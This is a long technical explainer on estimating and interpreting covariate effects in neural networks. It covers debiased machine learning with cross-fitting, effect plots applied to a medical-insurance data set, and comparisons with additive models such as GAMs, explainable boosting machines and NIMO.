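In observational data, the analyst must also estimate α. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, give the general form of the score and show that its remaining bias is

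−E[(f − f₀)(α̂ − α)]

where f₀ is the true expected response and α̂ is the estimated weight. The bias depends on the product of two errors, so it is small if both are small and zero if either function is exactly right. In the example, using 0.9x instead of x for α gives a corrected AME of 1.96. A 20 per cent error in the slope and a 10 per cent error in α leave an error of only 2 per cent.

Estimating a density and then differentiating it would be difficult, so Aradillas Fernández and colleagues instead choose the function α that minimises a loss. For the average derivative, the loss is the average of α² − 2∂α/∂x, and a second network can minimise it.

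The corrected AME describes the population, while the uncorrected one describes the fitted network. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a firm that will set prices with its fitted model. To predict the profit from those prices, the firm should treat the model as fixed and leave out the correction. The correction doesn't remove confounding, so the conditions for a causal reading still apply.

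### Why the rows have to be split

A large network can fit its training rows almost perfectly. Its residuals on those rows are then close to zero, and so is the correction, even if the slopes are badly wrong. Cross-fitting avoids this by computing the network's residuals only on rows left out of its training.

1. Split the rows into, say, five parts.
2. Estimate f and α on four parts, and compute ψ for the rows in the fifth.
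3. Repeat until every row has a value of ψ.
4. Average the values. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

Farrell and colleagues show how much cross-fitting can matter, using data on 27,985 US postal areas. They estimated how the share of people without health insurance differs between sparsely and densely populated states, after allowing for income per head. Without cross-fitting, the estimate was 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.15. Four versions with cross-fitting gave estimates between 1.5 and 2.7 points, with standard errors of 0.41 to 0.45. They think the smaller standard error is most likely a result of skipping cross-fitting, which makes the inference invalid.

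Splitting the data leaves fewer rows to train each network. In *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018), the same three economists chose not to split, arguing that deep networks need a lot of data. They proved that the method can work without splitting under stronger conditions.

### What the data must contain

Debiased estimation requires overlap, meaning that x must still vary among people with similar values of the other covariates. If x and z are jointly normal with correlation r, and x has variance 1, then v is 1 − r² and the standard deviation of α is 1/√(1 − r²). Collinearity inflates the standard error of a regression coefficient by the same factor, so the interval around a corrected AME widens similarly.

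The formula also relies on integration by parts, which fails when the density doesn't fall to zero at the ends of the range. For example, if ages are spread evenly between 18 and 64, the density is flat and α is zero for everyone, so the formula corrects nothing however wrong the network is. A forward difference has its own weight, p(x − d | z)/p(x | z) − 1, which requires data wherever a step ends. The analyst can leave out people whose step would go past 64 and adjust the weight to match.

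The estimates of f and α must also be accurate enough that the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, which happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Suppose each estimate has a typical error of 0.05, α has a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error of the AME is 0.01. The uncorrected AME could be off by 0.05, or five standard errors. After the correction, the bias is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a standard error.

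*Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024) notes that inference from the uncorrected average requires strong conditions that deep networks are unlikely to satisfy.

### Why an average is easier than a curve

Every row contributes to the correction of an AME, but the correction of a PD curve at age 40 has to come from people aged about 40, because only their residuals show whether the network is wrong there. If 10,000 people are spread evenly over 50 ages, there are 200 at each age. An average of 200 residuals has a standard error about seven times that of an average of 10,000, other things being equal. If the covariate is continuous, nobody may have exactly the chosen value. The analyst must then use a window around it, and narrower windows contain fewer people.

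A binary covariate is an exception because its PCE is a single point. For smoking, coded as t = 1 for smokers and 0 for others, the corrected score is

ψ = f(1, z) − f(0, z) + [t/π(z) − (1 − t)/(1 − π(z))][y − f(t, z)]

where π(z) is the probability that a person with covariates z smokes. The average of ψ is a corrected PCE with a valid interval, provided that π(z) stays away from 0 and 1 and both f and π are accurate enough.

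### Results for deep networks

*Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* tests this binary version in simulations with 10,000 rows, repeated 1,000 times. The nine networks had three to seven hidden layers, and the largest had seven layers of 80 nodes. The table shows the lowest and highest coverage of the 95% intervals across the nine networks. "Treatment" is the binary covariate of interest.

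| Response | Other covariates | Treatment at random | Treatment depends on covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 94.5–95.5% | 94.5–96.4% |
| Linear | 100 | 92.9–95.8% | 92.4–95.5% |
| Quadratic, with interactions | 20 | 92.9–95.4% | 92.6–95.3% |
| Quadratic, with interactions | 100 | 90.2–95.6% | 90.5–94.1% |

Over 1,000 repetitions, correct intervals would usually have coverage between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. In the hardest setting, 11 of the 18 results are below that range. Coverage of 90 per cent is still useful, but real data can be less favourable than these simulations, which used smooth polynomials and treatment probabilities between about 0.30 and 0.75. The theory assumes that the functions' degree of smoothness exceeds the number of covariates, which is a demanding condition when there are 100 covariates.

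None of these networks used regularisation. When the economists tried dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training, coverage usually remained accurate, but bias increased and the intervals grew longer. They advise caution with regularisation, whereas McInerney and Burke need a penalty to keep their covariance matrix usable.

The paper also analyses an experiment in which a retailer sent catalogues to two thirds of 292,657 customers. Eight networks, with between 4,622 and 17,992 weights, put the average effect on spending at between $2.37 and $2.61, each with an interval of about ±$0.33. The simple difference between the two groups was $2.56, and the spread of spending in the groups implies an interval of about ±$0.33 for it too, so the networks added little precision. The agreement between these estimates is little evidence of the networks' quality, because the retailer chose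 the customers at random. The treatment probability was therefore the same for everyone and easy to estimate, so the correction works even when f is poor. The networks' estimates for individual customers varied more, and the share with a negative estimated effect ranged from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent.

For continuous covariates, Farrell and colleagues recommend building a coefficient into the network. In their study of a South African lender, the probability that a customer applies for a loan is

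G(a(z) + b(z)r)

where G is the logistic function and r is the interest rate offered. The network's hidden layers produce an intercept a(z) and a slope b(z) for each customer, so b(z) is a logistic regression coefficient that varies between people. The correction then needs a two-by-two matrix for each customer instead of a matrix for all the weights. Farrell and colleagues point out that the average of b(z) is much easier to estimate than the average derivative of an unrestricted network. The price is an assumption that each person's log-odds change in a straight line with the interest rate.

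The lender had set interest rates at random for 40,507 customers, of whom 2,371 (5.9 per cent) applied. At the average rate of 8.4 per cent, the estimated slope was −0.263, with a 95% interval from −0.354 to −0.173, so one extra percentage point of interest lowers the chance of applying by about 0.26 percentage points. Farrell and colleagues call this an average marginal effect, but they calculate it with every customer's rate set to 8.4 per cent, which makes it the slope of the PD curve at that rate. A simple model without varying slopes gave −0.2505, well within the interval.

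The correction made more difference to a second estimate, the expected profit from setting the best rate for each customer. The corrected figure was about 5 cents per dollar offered, which was outside the interval calculated without accounting for errors in the fitted network.

Farrell and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations, each with 5,000 rows, a binary treatment and one other covariate. Coverage was between 93.8 and 94.4 per cent for three ways of computing the correction, with or without cross-fitting. Having only one other covariate makes this a much easier test than the 2018 simulations.

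Resampling can also help after debiasing. *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of interval for two neural-network methods. Percentile-bootstrap intervals had the coverage closest to 95 per cent at every sample size for both methods, and reached 95 per cent for one method at 2,000 rows. Bootstrapping a debiased estimate takes a lot of computation because each resample requires new estimates of both f and α, so the paper bootstrapped only two of its methods.

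## What did the method find in data on medical charges?

McInerney and Burke applied their tests and plots to the 1,338 simulated insurance records. They rescaled age, BMI, number of children and total charges to mean zero and unit variance, and coded sex, smoking and region as columns of zeros and ones. They fitted networks of different sizes, all with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01, and compared them by five-fold cross-validation and by the BIC. The cross-validated error stopped falling after two hidden nodes, and the BIC was lowest at two. With eight covariate columns, each extra node adds ten weights and raises the BIC's penalty by 72, so a third node would have had to improve the fit considerably to lower the BIC.

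The two-node network's error was $4,634, compared with $6,107 for the linear regression. *ECON 465* (Muratsu, 2026), a student report on the same data, gives the standard deviation of charges as $12,110. By that figure, the network explains about 85 per cent of the variance in charges among people left out of the fitting, and the regression about 75 per cent.

### Effects beside the linear coefficients

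The table gives effects in thousands of dollars. The third column shows each numeric coefficient multiplied by its covariate's standard deviation (14.05 years for age, 6.10 points for BMI and 1.21 for children), so it can be compared with a PCE plot whose step is one standard deviation.

| Covariate | Linear coefficient | Coefficient × SD | PCE in the network | Linear p-value | Wald p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
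| Age | 0.257 | 3.61 | Positive, largest near 45 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| BMI | 0.339 | 2.07 | Positive from about 20 to 35, otherwise near zero | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Children | 0.476 | 0.58 | Positive and nearly constant | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Smoker | 23.849 | – | 23.85 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Male | −0.131 | – | Close to linear coefficient | 0.693 | 0.101 |
| North-west | −0.353 | – | Close to linear coefficient | 0.459 | 0.415 |
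| South-east | −1.035 | – | Close to linear coefficient | 0.031 | 0.080 |
| South-west | −0.960 | – | Close to linear coefficient | 0.045 | 0.016 |

In the network's joint Wald tests, age, BMI, children, smoking and the south-west column are significant at the 5% level. The same five are significant in the regression, as is the south-east column. Each regional p-value is for a comparison between one region and the north-east, so neither set of tests shows whether region matters overall. Testing that would require a joint test of all three regional columns, which involves six weights in this network.

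Testing each weight separately would have given a different list of significant covariates. The weight from being male to the first hidden node is −0.11, which is significant at 5% on its own, but the joint p-value for sex is 0.101. The south-east column shows the same pattern.

The network adds little to the regression for the number of children. Its PCE is roughly flat and close to the regression's line, so $476 per child is a fair summary of both models.

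### One average for smoking, two very different groups

The effect of smoking is $23,850 in both models. The two estimates can differ when an effect varies between groups, but they probably match here because smoking is almost unrelated to the other covariates that affect charges. In Muratsu's summary, charges average $32,050 for smokers and $8,434 for non-smokers. This raw difference of $23,616 is within $250 of the adjusted one.

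The effect of smoking on charges depends strongly on BMI, which the average effect doesn't show. McInerney and Burke recalculated the effect with everyone's BMI set to one standard deviation below the mean (about 24.6) and then one above (about 36.8). It was much larger at the higher BMI. They made the same comparison between men and women and found no sign that sex changes the effect of smoking or region.

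Muratsu's regression includes the product of BMI and smoking, so it estimates the size of the interaction. The estimated gap in charges between smokers and non-smokers is $15,776 at a BMI of 25 and $30,086 at a BMI of 35. At the mean BMI of 30.66 it is $23,875, so all three models give similar average effects, including the plain regression, which cannot show how much the effect varies.

### Whose charges rise with BMI?

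McInerney and Burke read the BMI plot as evidence that charges rise with BMI among people who are normal weight, overweight or in the first class of obesity (a BMI of 30 to 35), but not among people with lower or higher BMIs. However, the plot averages over smokers and non-smokers, and the fitted network's weights suggest that nearly all of the effect occurs among smokers.

BMI acts almost entirely through the second hidden node, where its weight is 3.49. Smoking has a weight of 14.54 into the same node. One standard deviation of BMI is 6.1 points, so smoking moves the node as far as

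14.54 / 3.49 × 6.1 ≈ 25

points of BMI would. The node therefore switches on at a BMI about 25 points lower for smokers than for non-smokers. The PCE plot shows a single rise, somewhere around a BMI of 30. This has to be the smokers' rise, because the effect of smoking grows with BMI. The non-smokers' rise would come at a BMI of about 55, and the highest BMI in the data is 53.13.

Muratsu's regression shows the same pattern. Each point of BMI is associated with $1,454 more in charges for smokers and $23 more for non-smokers, though the figure for non-smokers is not significantly different from zero. Smokers make up 20.5 per cent of the rows, and weighting the two slopes by group size gives $317, close to the plain regression's coefficient of $339. That coefficient therefore averages over people as well as over values of BMI, and it describes neither group. The PCE curve shows how the effect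 varies with BMI but still averages over people. McInerney and Burke split the age plot by smoking. Splitting the BMI plot in the same way would have shown a nearly flat line for non-smokers and a tall hump for smokers.

The range from 20 to 35 refers to the BMI before the step is added. If the step is one standard deviation, adding half of it to the middle of the range, 27.5, puts the steepest part of the underlying curve at about 30.6. If smokers' charges jumped suddenly at a BMI of 30, the usual threshold for obesity, a network that smoothed out the jump would produce a similar plot. In that case, a smoker whose BMI rose from 21 to 26 would see no increase in charges, although the plot suggests one.

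*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) splits a covariate's effect on one prediction into a part it has on its own, measured against other people's data, and a part due to interaction. In a model of the insurance data, the interaction part for smoking changed sign at a BMI of 30. This confirms that smoking and BMI interact, but it doesn't show whether the effect of smoking jumps at that point or grows in a straight line with BMI. The interaction part would change sign near 30 in the straight-line case too, because Oh's method compares each person with the average, and the mean BMI is 30.66.

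### The effect of age

The PCE for age is positive throughout. It grows until a starting age of about 45 and then shrinks.

When McInerney and Burke drew the plot separately for smokers, the effect of age was largest for the youngest and fell with age. They explain this as young smokers having higher expenses and older smokers having lower charges, which confuses the change in charges with their level. The curve for smokers is positive at every age, so predicted charges rise as smokers get older, and they rise fastest among the young.

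The interaction again seems to arise in the first hidden node, based on the weights. Age acts mainly through this node, with a weight of 0.65 per standard deviation (14.05 years), and smoking has a weight of 1.78 into it. Smoking therefore moves a person along the node's S-shaped curve as far as 1.78 / 0.65 × 14.05 ≈ 38 years of age would. If the effect of age peaks at 45 for non-smokers, it peaks at about 7 for smokers, so the data include only ages at which the effect for smokers is falling. The weights imply that it drops by more than half between 18 and 50.

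The interaction between age and smoking may really be in the data, but a network with only two hidden nodes can hardly avoid producing one. One node models the combined effect of BMI and smoking, which leaves the other for age. The node for age must also capture part of the effect of smoking, because smokers with a low BMI still have much higher charges than non-smokers. Age and smoking therefore feed into the same curve, which flattens at the top, so the effect of each depends on the other.

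A regression that students often fit to these data includes age squared, and its slope for age rises from $117 a year at 20 to $303 at 45 and $445 at 64. In both this regression and the neural network, the effect of age is larger at 45 than at 20. The results differ after that because a quadratic can't level off and a logistic node can't keep getting steeper. The decline in the PCE plot is the least secure part of the analysis.

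### What changes with more hidden nodes

McInerney and Burke repeated the Wald tests with three, four and five hidden nodes. BMI, children and smoking were significant every time. Age was significant with two, three and five nodes but not with four.

The result at four nodes is more likely to reflect a problem with the test than the effect of age, because age's coefficient in the linear regression is more than 21 standard errors from zero. In tests on the weights into and out of each hidden node, no network had more than three nodes that looked significant, which McInerney and Burke take as a sign of redundancy. In their simulations, redundant nodes made irrelevant covariates look important, but here the test seems to have missed a covariate that clearly matters. The four-node network also follows their advice to keep the hidden layer no larger than the input layer, since it has four hidden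 nodes for eight input columns.

Anyone repeating the analysis would do well to look at the PCE curve for age in each network as well as the p-value. If the four curves are nearly the same, the lost significance reflects uncertainty about individual weights, not about the effect. McInerney and Burke report the tests for all four network sizes but show the curves only for the network with two nodes.

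Another weakness is that the method's likelihood assumes normal errors with equal variance. *LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) used the insurance data because that assumption is doubtful there. Its model is a GLM with two small networks attached, one that transforms the covariates nonlinearly and one that reshapes the error distribution, each within a limit that the analyst sets. The model learned a strongly skewed error distribution, in which most people's charges fall a little below the prediction and a few are far above it. Allowing for this skew considerably improved the fit to new data. The average effects can still be accurate when the errors are skewed, but the p-values and the width of the bands are less certain, especially for borderline results such as the regional ones.

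### Does the lower error come from one missing term?

The network's error was 24 per cent lower than the linear regression's. But the regression had no interaction terms, so its estimated effect of smoking couldn't vary with BMI. Regressions that include an interaction between smoking and BMI close most or all of the gap.

| Model | How the error was measured | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
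| Linear, no interactions (McInerney and Burke) | Five-fold cross-validation | $6,107 | 75% |
| Network with two hidden nodes (McInerney and Burke) | Five-fold cross-validation | $4,634 | 85% |
| Linear, with age, BMI and smoking only (Muratsu) | 268 test rows | $6,253 | 73% |
| Linear, with all covariates and BMI × smoking (Muratsu) | 268 test rows | $4,758 | 84% |
| Linear, with age squared and obesity × smoking | Rows used for fitting | $4,445 | 87% |

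Muratsu's second model has an error 24 per cent lower than the first, the same percentage drop as with the network. The second model also adds children, sex and region, but these can't explain much of the improvement, because a regression with all the covariates and no interaction still has an error of about $6,100.

The last row is the student regression with age squared, except that it multiplies smoking by an indicator for a BMI of at least 30 instead of by BMI itself. Smoking adds $13,405 to the charges of people with a BMI below 30 and $33,215 to those of people with a BMI of 30 or more. The error of $4,445 is slightly too low because it was measured on the rows used for fitting, but the difference is small with only 12 coefficients. The plain regression has an error of $6,062 on the rows used for fitting and $6,107 in cross-validation. On new data, the obesity model would probably have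 an error of about $4,500, slightly below the network's.

These figures come from different splits of the data, and the network's standard error is $144, so they don't establish which of the three better models is best. They do show that most of the network's advantage over the linear model could come from a single term, the product of obesity and smoking. An analyst who already suspected that the two reinforce each other could have had the same accuracy from ordinary least squares. For an analyst who didn't, the network is useful because it found the interaction without the analyst having to specify it.

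The product of BMI and smoking has to go into a model on a suitable scale. In *Modeling the Determinants of Individual Medical Expenditures*, Boughaleb, Yassine and Maoujoud fitted regressions to the logarithm of charges. The product was highly significant, with a coefficient of 0.0456, but after conversion back to the original scale the regressions explained only 17 to 25 per cent of the variance, while random forests and XGBoost explained 83 per cent. Effects multiply in a logarithmic model, so a year of age has to add nearly four times as many dollars for a smoker as for a non-smoker when each has the average charges for their group. The other models show no sign of such a difference, and building it in probably leads to huge predictions for older, heavier smokers.

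### What the coefficients alone could have shown

The plain regression table was enough to show that smoking has by far the largest effect, and how large that effect is on average. It also showed that charges rise with age and number of children, and that sex and region matter little. But it misleadingly suggested that each extra point of BMI goes with $339 more in charges for everyone, when the increase is close to zero for four people in five.

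One product term corrects that mistake and keeps the results in a table of coefficients, but it doesn't show that the BMI effect flattens above about 35. An analyst would need the obesity indicator or a curve for that. The age-squared term shows that the effect of age isn't constant. The interaction between age and smoking is the only finding that none of these regressions could confirm, because none of them includes a product of the two. Adding that product would be an easy way to check whether the pattern is in the data or comes from the shape of a two-node network.

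## When is it better to fit a model whose effects are visible by construction?

A PCE plot recovers an effect from a network that doesn't display one. Others argue that an analyst who wants to read effects should fit a model that displays them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models can often predict about as well as complex ones on tabular data. Where they do, the analyst can skip much of the work of averaging predictions and checking for hidden interactions.

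### Curves that need no averaging

The best-known model of this kind is the generalised additive model (GAM). Wood, in *Generalized Additive Models*, describes it as a GLM whose weighted sum contains smooth functions of the covariates:

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

Here g is the link, and each sⱼ is a curve that the software estimates from the data. The software builds each curve from simple pieces, such as short stretches of cubic polynomial, and uses a roughness penalty to stop the curve from following noise.

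To find the PD curve of x₁ on the link scale, set x₁ to x in every row and average:

PD(x) = s₁(x) + [β₀ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ₌₂ᵖ sⱼ(xᵢⱼ)]

The part in square brackets doesn't contain x, so it is a constant. The PD curve is therefore s₁ moved up or down, and the PCE is s₁(x + d) − s₁(x) in every row. All the ICE curves are parallel, so there are no opposite effects to cancel out. *Function Trees* (2024) notes that the vertical positions of such curves are arbitrary, because adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another doesn't change any prediction. Software usually centres each curve at zero.

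Correlated covariates don't distort this calculation, though they can make the curves imprecise, as in a linear regression. The result holds only on the link scale, which is log-odds for a logistic link.

The price of this simplicity is that a basic GAM has no interactions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) works out what that costs and finds that a reader of PD plots pays the same price. Suppose a network has learned

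f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

and the covariates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The PD curves are straight lines with a slope of 1. Adding them up gives x₁ + x₂, which accounts for two thirds of the variance in the network's predictions. The best additive model would also be x₁ + x₂ and would miss the same third. The difference is that the network still uses the product when it predicts.

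The network's effect plots and a GAM's curves can differ when covariates are correlated. Even so, someone who looks at only one plot per covariate learns little from the network that a GAM would not have shown, which weakens one argument for fitting the network. The extra information is in ICE curves and in plots split by a second covariate.

An analyst can add a surface for a pair of covariates to a GAM. Eight covariates make 28 possible pairs, so the analyst or the software has to choose among them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods learn surfaces with contours too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative gives each pair a single bell-shaped bump, which may be lopsided. On six data sets, it predicted about as well as standard GAMs and came close to models with unrestricted surfaces.

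### How much accuracy does an additive model lose?

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviews papers that tried both kinds of model on the same real data. Burke is also one of the two statisticians who proposed the PCE plot. The review covers 143 papers and 430 data sets, with a median of 1,400 rows and seven covariates. Ordinary feedforward networks account for 89 per cent of the comparisons. Of the networks whose depth was reported, 70 per cent had a single hidden layer, so this evidence is mostly about small networks.

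The papers declared the network better on 27 per cent of the data sets, the GAM better on 19 per cent, and the two equal on 9 per cent. The other verdicts were unclear, often because the paper was promoting a third model. Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported errors themselves, using

log(error of GAM / error of network)

A positive value favours the network. The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), 1 − R², or 1 − AUC, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They fitted a mixed-effects regression for each measure, which allows data sets from the same paper to have similar results. The table gives some of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks marking significance at the 5% level.

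| Term | RMSE | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.11 (0.28) | −1.84 (1.61) | −0.70 (1.11) |
| Large sample (2,800 rows or more) | 0.86 (0.44) | 2.76 (0.24)* | 1.03 (1.34) |
| Large sample, change per year | −0.06 (0.04) | −0.29 (0.05)* | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Many covariates (10 or more) | 0.35 (0.34) | 2.19 (0.70)* | 0.50 (0.82) |
| Many covariates, change per year | −0.03 (0.04) | −0.25 (0.09)* | −0.06 (0.08) |
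| Correlation within a paper | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

None of the intercepts differs significantly from zero, and Doohan and colleagues conclude that neither model is consistently better. The intercepts are weak evidence for this conclusion. In the RMSE regression, the intercept describes only engineering and computing data in 2011, with at most 350 rows, five covariates and six network parameters. The AUC intercept is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 1.3, so the GAM's loss could be less than a hundredth of the network's or almost four times as large. The raw ratios are better evidence because they scatter around zero with no strong trend over the years.

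In the AUC results, networks did better against GAMs on data sets with many rows or many covariates than on small ones, but both advantages shrank over time. At the estimated rates, they would have disappeared by about 2020. The RMSE and R² estimates have the same signs but aren't significant. The AUC estimates come from 111 data sets in only 37 papers, and they are too large to take literally, because a coefficient of 2.76 means a 16-fold change in the ratio of losses.

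Poor reporting limits what the review can explain. Only 21 per cent of the data sets were reported with the number of rows, the number of covariates and the size of the network. Few papers described how either model was tuned, which may be why results depend so strongly on the paper. When a paper included several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues took the best one. This favours the kind of model with more versions, since the lowest of ten errors on the same test data is partly luck. If papers usually included more networks than GAMs, the comparison is biased towards networks.

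More elaborate networks have an advantage in accuracy. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, rates models with the Elo system used for chess players. The neural networks RealMLP and TabM, when tuned and combined over several fits, have ratings of 1,569 and 1,552. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model fitted with decision trees, has 1,292. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 277 points means RealMLP would win about 83 per cent of direct comparisons. But the theory behind McInerney and Burke's confidence bands requires a small network, so an analyst who chooses a more elaborate one for its accuracy can no longer rely on that theory.

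Additive models with pairwise terms look stronger in some other tests. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had the best average rank across 40 data sets, just ahead of LightGBM, a popular gradient boosting method. On the 24 real data sets, LightGBM had a slightly higher mean AUC (0.9094 against 0.9080). In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves and pairwise surfaces to 300 data sets. Their model ranked 11th of 29 for numerical responses and 7th of 32 for classification. They report that a version without the surfaces did worse on every data set they tried.

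Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested extrapolation by removing a connected region from the middle of each data set, training on the rest and predicting the missing part. They used a search procedure to find regions that were hard to predict. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 data sets. The median difference in R² was about 0.12, though two extreme data sets raise the mean to 0.25. The test didn't include a neural network, whose smooth curves might also have extrapolated better than trees. Some of the additive model's curves had sharp bends where there were no data, so a visible curve needs the same check as a PD plot, with the observed values marked along the axis.

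### A network that keeps its coefficients

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, build a linear coefficient into a network. Their model is

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ[1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)], with gⱼ(0) = 0

where x₋ⱼ stands for all the covariates except xⱼ. A neural network produces the corrections gⱼ, which make each coefficient larger or smaller depending on the other covariates. The analyst first standardises every covariate, so 0 is its mean.

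The slope of the prediction with respect to xⱼ is

βⱼ[1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢβᵢ ∂gᵢ(x₋ᵢ)/∂xⱼ

When every covariate is at its mean, each xᵢ in the second sum is zero, and so is gⱼ. The marginal effect at the means (MEM) is therefore exactly the coefficient βⱼ.

Training the coefficients βⱼ and the network's weights together is difficult because each can compensate for changes in the other. Xu and colleagues remove the coefficients from the optimization.

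1. With the current network weights, compute the corrections and multiply each covariate by its 1 + gⱼ.
2. Regress the response on these altered covariates, with a penalty on large coefficients. For a ridge penalty, a formula gives the best β directly.
3. Change the network weights slightly in the direction that reduces the remaining error, and repeat.

A variant of the ridge penalty sets the coefficients of irrelevant covariates to zero. In practice, a single network computes all the corrections. It receives the covariates with xⱼ blanked out, plus a code for j.

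On simulated data with 200 training rows, NIMO had mean squared errors of 0.024, 0.197 and 0.380 with 5, 10 and 50 covariates. An ordinary network had errors of 1.109, 1.482 and 13.718. Xu and colleagues generated these data from formulas with NIMO's structure, so its large advantage is unsurprising. On three real data sets, NIMO's errors were generally similar to those of other methods, and it did best on the superconductor data.

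The coefficient can be exact and still say little about most rows. One of the simulated examples is

y = 3x₁[1 + tanh(10x₂)] − 3x₂[1 + sin(−2x₁)] + noise

NIMO correctly estimates a coefficient of 3 for x₁. But at x₁ = 0, the slope is 9 when x₂ = 0.5 and −3 when x₂ = −0.5.

Binary covariates cause a further problem because no one has the mean value of a binary covariate. Suppose each point of BMI adds $23 to charges for non-smokers and $1,454 for smokers. A coefficient of $317 gives those slopes with multipliers of 0.07 for non-smokers and 4.59 for smokers, but so does a coefficient of $1,000 with multipliers of 0.023 and 1.454. Both versions make the same predictions, so only the penalties and the network's smoothness determine which coefficient the software reports.

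NIMO also cannot capture curvature in a covariate's own effect, because its prediction is a straight line in xⱼ when the other covariates are at their means. Xu and colleagues show that the model fails on y = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² unless the analyst adds squared columns. With those columns added, the coefficient of x₁ no longer describes the whole effect of x₁, as in a linear regression with a squared term.

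### Additive curves from boosted trees

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) keeps the additive form of a GAM but builds each curve from decision trees. The software fits a small tree to the current residuals using only one covariate, adds a fraction of that tree to the covariate's curve, and moves on to the next covariate. After many rounds, each curve is a sum of small steps, so it can follow a sudden change that a smooth GAM curve would round off, such as a jump in charges at a BMI of 30. As with other tree models, effects have to be read as forward differences. Many EBMs also include surfaces for pairs of covariates.

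Until recently, confidence intervals for these curves required bootstrapping. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derived them by changing how the trees combine. Their method averages the trees instead of adding them up. As the number of rounds grows, the height of each curve at x settles down to a weighted sum of the observed responses, with weights r(x). If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the 95% interval is

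ŝ(x) ± 1.96 σ̂ ‖r(x)‖

where ‖r(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Averaging shrinks the curves because each new tree approximates λ times the current residual, where λ is the learning rate. A fit f to a signal y therefore settles where f = λ(y − f), or f = λy/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the fit is half the signal, and the software has to double it. A second version avoids the shrinkage by fitting each covariate's trees to what the other covariates leave unexplained. It also works when the covariates are somewhat correlated, while the first version needs either nearly unrelated covariates or a much smaller learning rate.

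The software groups each covariate's values into at most a few hundred bins, so the time to compute an interval doesn't grow with the number of rows. For a PCE, the analyst needs the standard error of a difference between two heights, which by the same reasoning is σ̂‖r(x + d) − r(x)‖.

Fang and colleagues compared the second version with a bootstrapped EBM on 1,000 simulated rows, measuring the coverage and width of intervals around the whole prediction.

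| Covariates | Method | RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrapped EBM | 0.514 | 29.0% | 0.386 |
| 5 | New method | 0.661 | 95.1% | 2.609 |
| 20 | Bootstrapped EBM | 0.583 | 51.1% | 0.801 |
| 20 | New method | 1.004 | 94.8% | 3.901 |

The bootstrap intervals are far too narrow. The new method's intervals have the right coverage, but they are five to seven times as wide, and its predictions are less accurate. With 20 covariates, its error is 72 per cent higher than that of the ordinary explainable boosting machine (EBM). The new method was faster, taking 12 seconds rather than 43.

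These intervals assume that the true relationship is additive and that the errors have the same variance everywhere. They aren't yet available for yes-or-no responses or pairwise terms. If two covariates interact, a narrow interval around a curve doesn't show how the effect differs between people. In tests on data about wine quality, obesity and air quality, both kinds of EBM predicted better than a linear model but worse than random forests and ordinary gradient boosting. Fang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interactions.

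### The case for plots after fitting

The main advantage of plotting a fitted network is that the analyst doesn't have to choose the interactions in advance. On the insurance data, McInerney and Burke found that their network predicted better than both the linear regression and a GAM, and split plots then showed that smoking and BMI interact. A GAM with a separate BMI curve for smokers could have represented this interaction, but the analyst would have had to think of it or search for it.

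Effect plots made after fitting also work for a model that is already in use. If an insurer sets premiums with a network, a customer or regulator needs to know how that network responds to age. A GAM fitted to the same records would describe those records, not the network, so its age curve could differ from the network's.

The third advantage is that the same calculation works for every model. Scholbeck and colleagues proved that a forward difference keeps only the terms that contain the changed covariate, whatever the model. An analyst can draw the PCEs of a linear regression, a GAM, an EBM and a network on the same axes, in dollars per year of age, and see where they differ. For a yes-or-no response, the analyst has to put them all on either the probability or the log-odds scale.

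### Choosing between them

An analyst can start by tuning a GAM and a network with similar care and cross-validating both on the same splits. If their errors are close, the GAM is the better-supported choice because its curves describe every row on the link scale and have established standard errors. Close errors are quite likely with only a few hundred rows, where the review gives little reason to expect a network to do better.

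If the network clearly outperforms the GAM, interactions are the likely reason, and split PCE plots or ICE curves can help find them. If one or two pairs of covariates account for most of the gap, the analyst can add those interactions to the GAM and compare again, preferably on new rows because the terms were chosen using the original data. The final GAM then displays these interactions directly. An EBM is a reasonable alternative if effects have thresholds. NIMO is suitable when most covariates are continuous and have roughly linear effects whose slopes depend on other covariates.

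The network is worth keeping when it still predicts better than a GAM that includes the obvious pairwise interactions, or when so many interactions matter that nobody could read all their surfaces. If the network is already used to make decisions, the plots have to show its predictions, however well a GAM would have performed.
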